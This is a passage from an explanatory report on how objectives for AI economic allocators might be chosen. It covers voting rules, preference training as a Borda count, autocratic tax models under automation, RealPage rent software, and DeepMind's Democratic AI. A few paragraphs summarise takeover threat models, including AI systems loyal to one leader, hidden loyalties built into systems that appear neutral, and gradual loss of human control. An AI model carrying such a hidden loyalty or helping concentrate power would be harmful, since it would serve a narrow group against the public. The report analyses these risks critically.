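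But adding up the scores assumes that losing one point is equally bad for each voter and that all three voters count equally. The vote was meant to help decide how to weigh people's welfare, so using this method assumes part of the answer. It also rewards exaggeration. The package with the lowest total is the average of the three ideals, so the second voter could get the inequality aversion of 3 she really wants by claiming to want 9.

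If the objective includes reducing inequality, voters also have to provide more information. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, study very large electorates in which voters compare pairs of options. One comparison per voter is enough to find the option with the highest total welfare. It can't show how unequally that welfare is spread, because an even split could mean that nobody has a strong preference or that two groups have strong, opposing preferences. Two comparisons per voter are enough to tell these cases apart. The proof assumes that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength, so it too relies on a comparison between people that the ballots don't provide.

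Voters could instead vote on each number separately, with the median ballot deciding it. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that designers can add fixed ballots without giving anyone a reason to lie. If a constitution adds two ballots at 1 to the five in the first example, the result moves away from 1 only when at least four of the five voters want to move it in the same direction. Kim Border and James Jordan extended this kind of result to several numbers in 1983. They showed that when a voter's preferences about one number don't depend on the others, any method that gives no one a reason to lie and respects unanimous agreement has to decide each number separately.

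Taking the median of each number separately also has drawbacks. In the table, the medians are an inequality aversion of 0 and a discount rate of 0, which is package C, but two of the three voters prefer package A. With three numbers, the medians can be worse for every voter than another option. Suppose each of three voters wants a different number set to 1 and the other two set to 0. Two of the three voters want 0 for each number, so every median is 0, and each voter scores the result as 1, where lower is better. Setting all three numbers to one-third would give every voter a score of about 0.67.

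The discount rate also violates Border and Jordan's condition if it follows the usual formula, impatience plus the product of inequality aversion and growth. If growth is 2 per cent, a voter who wants a discount rate of 2 per cent should vote for zero impatience if inequality aversion will be 1, but for 1 per cent if it will be 0.5. The voter has to guess the result of the vote on inequality aversion, unless somebody decides which vote comes first.

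How much this matters depends on how people disagree. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that nobody gains by lying if people vote separately on each case an AI will face. They assume that a person's welfare is a weighted sum of an option's features. They also analyse choices people made in four experiments. In those about allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, people differed mostly in how strong their preferences were. In those about moral dilemmas and chatbot answers, they disagreed about which options were better. The kidney and food results are mildly encouraging for an AI that allocates goods, though they cover only two kinds of goods.

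Another option is to choose by lottery. If A, B and C are the only packages, and each beats one rival by two votes to one, a lottery could give each a one-third chance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses lotteries of this kind, which do as well as possible in the worst case when the designer sees only anonymous, noisy comparisons. A chatbot can easily vary its answers, but it would be much harder to run an economy whose discount rate depended on an annual draw, because nobody could plan a pension or a power station around that rate.

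Deliberation is meant to change preferences before the vote. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean reported in 2013 that after people discussed an issue in organised groups, their rankings came closer to being single-peaked, especially on issues that had received little attention. If voters come to see a choice as lying along one line, such as more or less redistribution, the median works even if they still disagree about how much they want. But whoever chooses the experts, briefing papers and options can influence the result. AI systems can now help groups draft shared positions, and if the company that built the allocator also supplied the AI mediator, it would influence its own instructions.

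### Hayek's warning

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek argues that voters in a democracy may agree that the economy needs a plan without agreeing on what it is for, like people who set off on a journey together before choosing a destination. A full plan has to rank a vast number of competing needs, and people agree about only a few of them. Parliament can't solve this by compromise, because a plan that members amend clause by clause stops fitting together. One amendment might add steel mills while another takes away the coal they need.

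So parliament hands the job to experts. They have no agreed ranking of needs, so they have to impose one. Meanwhile, parliament looks more and more useless, and the public starts to want a leader who can get things done without it. Hayek thought such a leader would find it easiest to unite people against an enemy, and that the system would then promote people who were willing to do anything.

Mixed economies, which combine markets with extensive state intervention, are strong evidence against a broad version of this argument. Britain and Sweden both had extensive state intervention, and neither came under the rule of a strongman. After 1945, Britain nationalised its coal mines, railways and electricity supply, and kept some rationing until 1954, but voters still removed the Labour government in 1951. In Sweden, public spending passed half of national output in the 1970s, and the Social Democrats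 lost office in 1976 after dominating government for four decades.

Hayek's defenders reply that he was writing about comprehensive planning, and the book does accept a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter and clothing, as well as limits on working hours. This is a fair reading, but it leaves little evidence for or against his argument. No country with Soviet-style planning was a democracy. But in most of them, communist parties had taken power by force or with Soviet backing before they introduced the plan, so planning can't have caused the dictatorship there. The closest test in a democracy came during the Second World War, when Britain and the United States rationed goods and controlled many prices. They later gave up most of these powers. But Hayek's argument is about people who don't share an aim, and nearly everyone in those countries wanted to win the war.

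Parson's scheme answers one part of the argument well. If some legislators want an inequality aversion of 1, others want 1.4, and they settle on 1.2, Max can still calculate a coherent set of prices, because all of them come from the same formula. The compromise won't produce steel mills without coal. But the four numbers don't determine who has standing, how Mini-Max infers people's welfare, or how to combine clean air and waterfalls in one weight. If legislators can't agree on these questions, or never hear about them, the engineers will have to answer them. This is the delegation to experts that Hayek predicted, even if it never leads to the strongman he also predicted.

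### Voting on more of the decisions

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want the public to have a say in more of these decisions. They identify eight points in the development of an AI system where a vote could be held, from deciding whether to build it to choosing which information it uses once it is running. For several of these points, they suggest a voting method that theorists have already studied. The examples in the last column apply their ideas to an AI allocator.

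| Decision | Suggested method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to permit the system | Elect a short list of tests, then take the median pass mark for each | The largest acceptable error in estimating how much heating a household needs |
| Which data to use | Divide the data between types according to people's preferences | How far to rely on purchases, surveys and medical records |
| How to label the data | Use the majority's label, or record how opinion was split | Whether a particular flat counts as overcrowded |
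| Which kind of model to build | Vote among the models that can do the job | Whether to give up some accuracy for prices that are easier to explain |
| Which values to train into it | Elect a set of principles, much as voters elect a committee | Whether medical need comes before willingness to pay |

The same authors propose a useful test, which is to run the system once with the public's input and once without it, then ask people which result they prefer. If they prefer the result without public input, the voting procedure has failed.

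Nobody has yet run this framework. Bachmann and colleagues leave open who should vote at each point, and they acknowledge that developers could dismiss public opinion by appealing to technical requirements. They also think some groups may deserve more influence over some decisions, and would let a democratic process, such as a council advised by experts, decide how much, but somebody has to choose the council's members. More votes also create more opportunities to set the agenda. The order of the votes matters here as well, because the data people choose may rule out the model they would have wanted.

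### When the ballots are ratings

Companies already collect people's judgments at one of these points. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, raters see two answers and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model on the pooled choices to score answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. An AI allocator could learn its objective the same way, from people's choices between pairs of plans.

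The standard method assumes that the chance of a rater choosing plan X over plan Y is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

where r(X) and r(Y) are the plans' scores. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. When it has found them, each plan's predicted average rate of winning equals its real one, so plans that win more often get higher scores. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule in the eighteenth century that ranks candidates in the same order. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) contains a proof that standard preference training follows Borda's rule when raters differ in ways the training data don't record. The match is exact if there is enough data and each plan can have any score.

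Suppose 100 raters compare three plans for a housing budget. Sixty rank the plans X, Y, Z, and the other forty rank them Y, Z, X. Plan X beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40, so its average winning rate is 60 per cent. Plan Y gets 40 per cent against X but 100 per cent against Z, an average of 70 per cent. Training therefore gives Y the highest score, although most raters put X first.

That may be a good result, because Y is nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda's rule tends to favour broadly acceptable compromises over options that divide people. But Y wins only because the raters also saw Z. Without Z, X would win by 60 to 40. This dependence on Z breaks Arrow's fourth condition and gives whoever chooses the comparisons much the same power as the chair who sets the order of voting. Adding near-copies of Z would raise Y's average further. Researchers have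 designed a correction that gives less weight to plans that are similar to many others, but the designers then have to decide what counts as similar.

A step that looks like routine data cleaning can also change the winner. Some developers replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before training. In the housing example, X then wins both of its contests and gets the highest score, so the same opinions from the same 100 people can produce two different objectives.

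Training can even produce a ranking that contradicts a unanimous vote. A real reward model calculates every plan's score from the same internal settings, so it can't score each plan independently. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, illustrate this with a single rater. Suppose she gives each plan half a point per unit of output and one point per unit of fairness. The first plan has one more unit of output than the second, and they are equally fair. The third has 0.1 units less output than the second but is 0.1 units fairer, so she slightly prefers the third to the second. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in output. If the total size of the model's settings is limited, training devotes nearly all of it to output, and the model ranks the second plan above the third. With many raters, their disagreements can impose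 a similar limit.

Earlier work had shown that this can happen to simple reward models even when all the raters agree about a pair. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that some more flexible models, including simple neural networks of any fixed width, can fail too. They also show that training respects unanimity in an idealised case where the comparisons cover every direction evenly and the differences are all the same size. These proofs show that the failure is possible but don't establish how often it happens. They suggest the choice of comparisons deserves as much scrutiny as the choice of raters.

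Under the assumptions that Wojtowicz and colleagues make, if the system faces the same mix of questions in use as it did in training, its average effect on each person's welfare is the same as if it picked a random rater for every question and followed that rater's choice. People who aren't in the pool have no chance of being picked, so a company that trained an AI allocator this way would decide whose choices count when it hired the raters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the training formula to a hidden ballot box, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the result doesn't reflect society's preferences.

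## What follows when one ruler, firm or small group sets the objective?

A ruler or firm could give an AI allocator an objective that serves only that ruler or firm, and the AI might then work exactly as intended. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment that writers on AI safety often treat as one. An AI has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effect on others. It has social alignment if its goals fit those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

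One of their examples is Mark, who builds a system to increase the use of a social network and finds that it is making users more politically polarised. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he left something he cares about out of the goal. If he doesn't mind, the same software is doing what he wants, and only social alignment has failed. Better engineering would help in the first case, but in the second it would make the system more effective at something that harms people. Mark would then need an outside reason to change course, such as a law or a tax.

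In theory, a perfect altruist would need no outside pressure, because he would want exactly what society wants. But Korinek and Balwit point out that if he misjudges what people want, or they change their minds, he becomes a dictator. The risk is greatest where no democratic process can correct him.

Most rulers and firms are not perfect altruists. Under a narrow objective, which serves one ruler, firm or small group, everyone else counts only as a means. They can still fare well, as long as the operator needs their labor.

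### Why a selfish ruler leaves people something

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, tries to explain why most subjects of the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang in 1920s China apparently preferred him to roving bandits. Feng used his army to fight the bandits, but he also taxed his subjects heavily and continuously, whereas a bandit robbed them and soon moved on. Olson argues that people have little reason to produce what the next bandit will take. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out does better by taking only part of what people produce, because they then have a reason to plant next year's crop.

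Mancur Olson and Martin McGuire turned this idea into a mathematical model. In a simple version, an economy produces 100 units when there is no tax, and output falls in proportion as the tax rate t rises:

output = 100(1 − t)

An autocrat who wants as much revenue as possible sets the tax rate t to maximise 100t(1 − t). He collects 24 units at a rate of 40 per cent, 25 at 50 per cent and 24 at 60 per cent, so he chooses 50 per cent. Output falls from 100 units to 50, and his subjects keep 25, so they lose 75 units while he gains 25.

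He also has a reason to build things. At a tax rate of 50 per cent he receives half of any increase in output, so he will pay 10 for a road that raises output by 25, but not for one that raises it by 15. His subjects would want both roads, but they are still much better off than under the bandits.

### Rulers who also earn a living

A ruling group that earns money in the market loses some of its own income when taxes reduce output. If F is its share of market income and it keeps all the tax revenue, its total income is

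100(1 − t)[t + F(1 − t)]

This is highest when

t = (1 − 2F) / (2(1 − F))

or at zero if F is more than a half. When F is zero, the formula gives the autocrat's 50 per cent. When F is a quarter, the tax is a third and output is about 67. The group's income rises from 25 to about 33, while everyone else's falls from 75 to about 33. When F is a half or more, the group doesn't tax at all, because it would lose more in the market than it gained in revenue.

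McGuire and Olson (1996) prove a general version of this result in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. They call a group with a large enough share of market income a "super-encompassing" interest. It takes nothing for itself and provides the ideal amount of public goods, such as roads and courts. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, by Azfar and McGuire, says that such a group treats the powerless rest of the population "as well as it treats itself".

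The model is therefore fairly reassuring about majorities. Olson assumes that democratic politicians are as selfish as any bandit and will buy votes with other people's money. Even so, they stop at a lower tax rate than an autocrat, because their voters also live on market income. But a majority of voters may earn less than half the income. If 60 per cent of the people earn 40 per cent of it, they will choose a tax of about 17 per cent. The result also covers only what a majority gains from a general tax, not cases where the majority singles out a minority's property or wants to hurt the minority.

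Local democracy offers limited protection against an autocrat. Azfar and McGuire imagine one who lets a province tax itself and spend the money as its people wish, and they prove that the province will neither tax nor spend. With the numbers above, the autocrat already takes 50 per cent. Raising one more dollar would cost the province's people about two dollars of income, because it would discourage work further. Spending that dollar on roads would raise output by about two dollars, but the autocrat would take one and leave the people with the other. So if a national AI allocator had a narrow objective, letting cities add their own taxes and services might change very little.

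### How the bargain breaks down

An autocrat's restraint depends on his expecting to stay in power. Suppose a workshop is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax. A king who expects to reign for 30 years gains more by taxing it, but one who expects to fall within a year gains more by seizing it. No court can make an absolute ruler keep a promise not to seize it. Olson thinks subjects therefore had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". An AI allocator doesn't grow old, but whoever controls it may still fear a coup, and so have the same reason to seize property.

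In the model, everyone also pays the same rate on everything they produce. A well-informed AI could extract more by ordering people to hand over the first 60 units they produce and letting them keep the rest. Extra work would then be untaxed, so people who couldn't escape the quota would have as much reason to produce 100 units as they would without any tax. The ruler would get 60 units instead of 25. Olson credits Stalin with pioneering a system of this type, which paid little for ordinary work and much more for extra output, and he thinks it helps explain how the Soviet Union became a superpower. An AI that knew what each person could produce could set everyone a different quota, so the information it needs to serve people well would also help it exploit them.

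In all these cases, the ruler leaves people something because he needs them to produce. The following extension, which is this report's own and not McGuire and Olson's, removes that need. Suppose machines produce the 100 units whatever people do. Taxes no longer reduce output, so the autocrat collects 100t and takes everything. A ruling group's income is

100[F + (1 − F)t]

which rises with the tax rate whenever F is below 1. A group that earned half of all market income, and so had no reason to tax anyone, can now double its income from 50 to 100 by taking the rest.

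The change begins long before machines produce everything. The table shows the tax rate each ruler would choose if a higher tax reduced people's output but left machines' output unchanged.

| Share of untaxed output that machines produce | Autocrat | Group earning a quarter of market income | Group earning half of market income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| A quarter | 67% | 50% | 17% |
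| A half | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| Three-quarters | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Once machines produce half of the output, an autocrat who has to tax everything at one rate does best by setting it at 100%. He takes all 50 units the machines produce, and people have no reason to work. If he can tax machines separately, he takes all of their output and half of what people produce. People then keep 12.5 units, compared with 25 before the machines arrived, and they keep less as machines take over more of the work.

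This assumes that the machines keep running by themselves. If private investors had to replace them, a tax of 100 per cent would eventually leave the ruler with worn-out machines. He would have to pay for new ones himself or let investors make a profit, but neither would help people who had nothing to invest.

### What the model leaves out

Real rulers sometimes care about their subjects. In the original model, a little concern has the same effect as a stake in the market. If the autocrat values a dollar of his subjects' income a quarter as much as a dollar of his own, he sets the tax at a third, and if he values it half as much, he doesn't tax them at all. Once machines do all the work, neither degree of concern protects anyone, because taking a dollar from a subject no longer reduces output, and the autocrat gains from taking it as long as he values his own dollar more.

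That conclusion is too bleak in one respect, because it assumes that the ruler's millionth dollar is worth as much to him as his first. Suppose instead that welfare is logarithmic, as in the two-person example, with a welfare weight of 99 for the ruler and 1 for everyone else together. If the economy produced 100 units, the AI would give the ruler 99 and the others 1. If machines raised output to 10,000 units, the others would get 100, as much as the whole economy used to produce. So in a rich enough economy, a ruler who cared only slightly about other people could still leave them much better off. This would help less with things that machines can't multiply, such as land, and people would depend on the ruler continuing to care about them.

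The model also ignores revolt. Olson thought this omission mattered less than it seems, because each rebel takes the full risk and receives only a tiny share of the benefit. He thought autocrats who are determined enough can survive even when they cause terrible suffering. But people who don't rebel can still strike, emigrate or work badly, and exploited players in economic experiments often stop contributing. Most of these responses put little pressure on a ruler who doesn't need people's work.

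A ruler usually needs supporters as well as workers. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, acknowledges that the king in this kind of model spends nothing on keeping power and faces no conflicts within his government. A real king has to pay generals and officials who might otherwise replace him, and he may face rivals he can't defeat. Olson thinks democracy first appears when no leader can overpower the others, as in England after 1689, so they settle for a parliament, independent courts and a bill of rights. Such rights can stop a ruling group from taking everything even when it would profit from doing so. The model leaves out these rights, so although it shows that rulers would gain from a 100 per cent tax, it doesn't predict that they would impose one.

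### The intelligence curse and related arguments

Several works published in 2025 argue that AI would also weaken the protections that the model leaves out. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, starts from a point close to the extension above: states and firms pay for schools, training and health care partly because they need capable workers. If AI does the work, they lose that reason to invest in people, much as a government that lives on oil revenue has less need for prosperous taxpayers.

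The treatment of pensioners is evidence against a simple version of this argument. They produce little for the market, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Votes could protect people without jobs in the same way. But pensioners live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and nobody knows how well votes would protect people if hardly any voters were needed for production. Broad ownership of the machines would also help, but it isn't enough by itself. In the extension, even a group that owned most of the economy would gain by taking the rest, so small shareholders would still need courts that the group had to obey.

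*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose power even without a greedy ruler. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them to work, pay taxes and take part. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage, and its competitors have to follow. As people lose economic importance, they also lose influence over the governments that might have protected them. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the owners and officials at the top could eventually lose control. If that happened, a narrow objective might no longer serve even the people who set it.

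The tax model doesn't explain how one person or a small group could take control in the first place. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A coup usually needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems loyal to one leader could replace these people. Developers could also build a hidden loyalty into a system that appears to serve everybody, or keep the most capable systems for themselves.

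These works identify plausible ways for people to lose bargaining power, but all of them extrapolate. Whether AI can replace soldiers matters as much as whether it can replace factory workers. If a ruler with fully automated factories still needs a million people to police the country, those people can demand a share of the output.

### What oil can tell us

Oil states are the closest real comparison, because a few thousand workers can produce most of a government's revenue. In a 2001 study, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he controlled for income and other differences. He suggested that governments with oil can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

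Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Countries with oil may be authoritarian for other reasons, so Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century. They found no sign that growing reliance on natural resources made countries less democratic, and some of their results suggested the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the same data show harm to democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. Their reply is reasonable, because a ruler can't fund a government with oil profits that go to shareholders abroad. But it means the best evidence for a political curse comes from a few decades.

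Research on economic growth is just as divided. A 2016 review by Tomas Havranek, Roman Horvath and Ayaz Zeynalov found that about 40 per cent of estimates showed natural resources slowing growth, another 40 per cent showed no effect and 20 per cent showed a benefit.

Individual countries differ even more. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang has ruled since 1979, and much of the population has stayed poor. Qatar's monarchy gives citizens generous services and pays for them largely from oil and gas. The model with a purely selfish autocrat can't explain this generosity. But most of Qatar's residents are foreign workers, who do much of the labour, don't get the same benefits, and count for little in the state's objective.

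So oil wealth doesn't always lead to tyranny, and the institutions a country had beforehand seem to matter a great deal. The evidence partly supports the intelligence curse as a warning about countries where power is already concentrated, but gives much less reason to expect the same in established democracies. Oil states are an imperfect comparison, though, because none has ever been able to do without nearly all human labour.

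### Software that sets rents

Firms usually have a much smaller stake in the economy than rulers do. Olson's rule is that a group has reason to keep taking more until each extra dollar it takes costs society $1 divided by the group's share of national income. A typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity, so it has little reason to stop before each extra dollar costs society $100.

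RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to apartment owners and managers. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two of its products worked. Landlords supplied data they would normally hide from competitors, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. RealPage's models predicted how likely prospective tenants were to apply and current tenants were to renew, and the software used these predictions to recommend rents. Rules called "guardrails" overrode the models in ways that, according to the department, tended to push rents above the competitive level.

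The software's objective was landlords' revenue. Tenants' behaviour mattered because empty flats bring in no rent, but the rent's effect on their lives did not count in itself. This could be perfect direct alignment, since the landlords were the paying customers.

Software that sets rents for landlords jointly can lead to higher rents than software that serves each landlord separately. In a simple example, two landlords own similar buildings. If both charged nothing, each would let 300 flats. Each loses one tenant for every $5 it adds to its own rent and gains one for every $10 its rival adds to theirs. If each maximises its own revenue, both charge $1,000 a month and let 200 flats. If they maximise their joint revenue, both charge $1,500 and let 150. Their revenue rises by only an eighth, but rents rise by half and 100 households have to look elsewhere.

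This is compatible with Olson's view that broader interests do less harm, because a group of landlords is broader on only one side of the market. It has a larger stake in rents than a single landlord does, but no stake in tenants' incomes. If the tenants had owned half of the buildings, they would have had a reason to object to the higher rent.

Estimates of the real effect are much smaller than the effect in this example. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using pricing software raised rents faster in booms and cut them faster in downturns, which looks like an efficiency gain. But they also found evidence of coordination, which they estimated added about $25 a month to the average rent in these buildings. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at about $70 a month, or $3.8 billion for renters nationwide in 2023. Both estimates depend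 on a model of what rents would have been without coordination.

Anecdotes are weaker evidence. ProPublica reported that, according to prosecutors, one landlord raised rents by more than 25 per cent within 11 months of adopting the software, but market rents may have been rising anyway. RealPage's lawyer said its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that landlords didn't have to follow the software's recommendations. But landlords can still coordinate if enough of them choose to follow the recommendations. According to WSOC-TV, North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

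The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the suit in January 2025. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a federal judge approved the department's settlement with the company in May 2026. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. With narrow exceptions, it may no longer use rival landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. It may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Any limits on price changes must treat increases and decreases alike, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. These terms make it harder for landlords to coordinate, but the software can still maximise each landlord's revenue.

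Renters also won compensation. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported that a court in Tennessee had approved class settlements of nearly $360 million with RealPage and landlords. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court didn't rule on whether they broke the law. If the White House estimate is right, the payment is less than a tenth of what renters overpaid in 2023 alone.

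North Carolina is still pursuing its own claims, and a group of states argues that the federal settlement doesn't end theirs (*States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, Law360). A judge has ruled that five other attorneys general can seek fines and court orders but can't claim damages for residents, because the renters' settlements cover those (*AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, Law360). One of the five, the District of Columbia, will no longer go to trial in March 2027 (*RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*, Law360).

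New York went further than the federal settlement and banned landlords from setting rents using recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". On 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked that provision. Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* explains that the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which the US constitution protects, even though software generates them. New York would therefore have to show a reasonable fit between the law and its goals. The judge called the decision a "close call", and the state has asked her to reconsider. If her reasoning stands, American legislatures will find it harder to regulate AI systems that advise firms on prices. The ruling concerned advice to landlords who make the final decision, so it leaves open whether an AI that set rents itself would have the same protection.

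## When does a majority's objective become tyrannical?

McGuire and Olson's tax model is fairly reassuring about majorities, but only because everyone in it pays the same tax rate. An AI allocator could set different prices for different people, so a majority that controlled its objective could make one particular minority pay, which would be tyranny in some cases and ordinary politics in others.

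### Losing a vote

Almost every vote has losers. If a legislature sets the objective's inequality aversion at 1.2, voters who wanted 0.5 will think their taxes are too high and voters who wanted 2 will think the poor get too little, but neither group lives under a tyranny. Boston parents who opposed new school start times lost the vote but soon got the old timetable back.

In *Federalist 10*, a 1787 essay defending the proposed American constitution, James Madison complained that legislatures too often decided measures by "the superior force of an interested and overbearing majority". He defined a faction as a group of citizens who share a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or the community's lasting interests, and said that a majority can be a faction. He objected to what such a majority wants, since majorities are supposed to win votes.

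In *Democracy in America* (1835), Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that all authority comes from the majority, but he called it "impious and detestable" to say that a people may therefore do anything. He compared a nation to a jury, which applies the law of justice but cannot change it. The comparison doesn't help much when the majority and the minority disagree about what justice requires.

In 1861 John Stuart Mill asked whether a white majority would treat a black minority fairly, or a Catholic majority a Protestant one, or the reverse. People can't easily move between these groups before the next election. The encyclopedia entry *Tyranny of the Majority* lists the reforms Mill proposed, including proportional representation and extra votes for the educated. The extra votes would have protected one minority by giving it more power over everybody else.

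These arguments suggest four conditions that make a lost vote dangerous: the same people keep losing, they lose something basic such as food or housing, they can't leave, and they can't get the decision reversed.

Tocqueville noticed that American parties accepted the majority's power because each hoped to use it one day, a hope that a permanent minority doesn't have. But neither permanent defeat nor severe harm is enough on its own to make a majority tyrannical. A small party can lose every vote on inheritance tax for fifty years without being tyrannised, and a democracy at war may conscript people whose side won the last election.

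The more of the economy an AI allocator covers, the harder it is to leave. A tenant can sometimes escape one landlord's pricing software by moving across town, but escaping a country's prices means emigrating, and another country has to let them in. The losers' ability to reverse the majority's decision depends partly on whether they can still organise and vote. It also depends on the harm. A new majority can cut a tax, but some harms are permanent, such as the death of a patient waiting for a liver.

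Northern Ireland came close to meeting all four conditions. The Unionist Party, which drew its support mainly from Protestants, won every election to the region's parliament from 1921 until Britain suspended that parliament in 1972. Some Unionist councils favoured Protestants when allocating public housing. Until the late 1960s, only householders and their spouses could generally vote in local elections, so a Catholic couple without a home of their own could not vote against the council that had refused them one. Many Catholics emigrated. In 1969 an official commission under Lord Cameron found that the complaints about housing were justified, though historians disagree about how widespread the discrimination was. As part of the remedy, a new central agency took over public housing in 1971 and allocated it using a written points scheme.

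### Counting votes and adding up welfare

Suppose a measure makes 60 people better off by 1 unit of welfare each and 40 people worse off by 5 each. It passes 60 to 40 even though total welfare falls by 140, because the votes record whether each person gains or loses but not how much.

If people could bargain and transfer welfare as easily as money, the 40 might compensate the 60 winners for dropping the measure. Each of the 40 could give up 3 units, enough to give each of the 60 winners 2. Both groups would prefer this to the measure. But if the same 60 people always formed the majority, they would then have a reason to propose another harmful measure and be compensated again.

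An AI that maximised total welfare would reject the measure, but it would accept one that gave 95 people 1 unit each and left the other 5 worse off by 10 each, because the total would rise by 45. A majority would approve it too, by 95 to 5, so neither method protects the five.

How bad this is depends a great deal on whether the same five people always lose. Suppose the AI makes 20 such decisions. If a different five people lose each time, everyone loses once, gains 19 times, and ends up 9 units better off. If the same five lose every time, each of them ends up 200 units worse off and everyone else 20 units better off. Total welfare rises by 900 in both cases, so an objective that counts only the total gives them the same score.

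The first measure leaves everyone worse off even if people take turns being in the majority. After five decisions in which everyone is in the minority twice, each person has gained 3 units and lost 10. People who expected to take turns would want a rule against such measures, but members of a permanent majority would have no reason to want one, since each would have gained 5 units.

Giving extra weight to large losses only partly solves the problem. If the AI counts the five people's losses double, they outweigh the 95 people's gains by 100 to 95. With 950 winners, the gains outweigh the losses again. Under any fixed weight, enough small gains can outweigh a few people's ruin, and an AI that sets prices for 50 million people will often find enough of them.

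The AI could also compensate the losers, if it can transfer the gains. Each of the 95 winners would have to give up about 53 per cent of their gain to leave the five no worse off. But an AI that maximises the total has no reason to do this, because moving welfare from one person to another leaves the total unchanged.

### Democratic AI

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI trained directly on a majority objective. The team, mostly from the AI company DeepMind, trained it to divide money between people in a game in a way that would win their votes.

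The game has four players and lasts ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, with the amounts fixed for the whole game. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and then a referee divides it among the players. Players could earn real money.

The researchers compared the AI with three standard rules for dividing the fund. Suppose the players receive 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and contribute them all, and the fund grows from 22 coins to 35.2. The strict egalitarian rule gives each player an equal share of 8.8 coins. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution, which is 16 coins for the richest and 6.4 for each of the others. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed,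 so here everyone again gets 8.8 because they all contributed everything.

Under both egalitarian rules, the richest player would have done better by keeping the 10 coins. The others would then get less, 6.4 each under the liberal egalitarian rule and 4.8 under the strict one. In a first experiment with real players, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more, but the richest player didn't.

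Training the AI on live players would have been too slow and expensive, so the team used data from about 4,000 earlier participants to train neural networks that imitated how people contribute. These simulated players also voted, and were more likely to choose the rule that had paid them more relative to their starting coins, because this best predicted how real people voted. The AI then adjusted its rule 10,000 times to win more simulated votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a preliminary tournament. The researchers found no majority cycles in that tournament.

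New participants then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the standard rules, without knowing which was which, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. Each rule's chance of being played again equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
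| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to the coins each player contributed | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of their coins each player contributed | 54.5% |

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but 62.4 per cent of voters preferred the AI. The human referees tended to give poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

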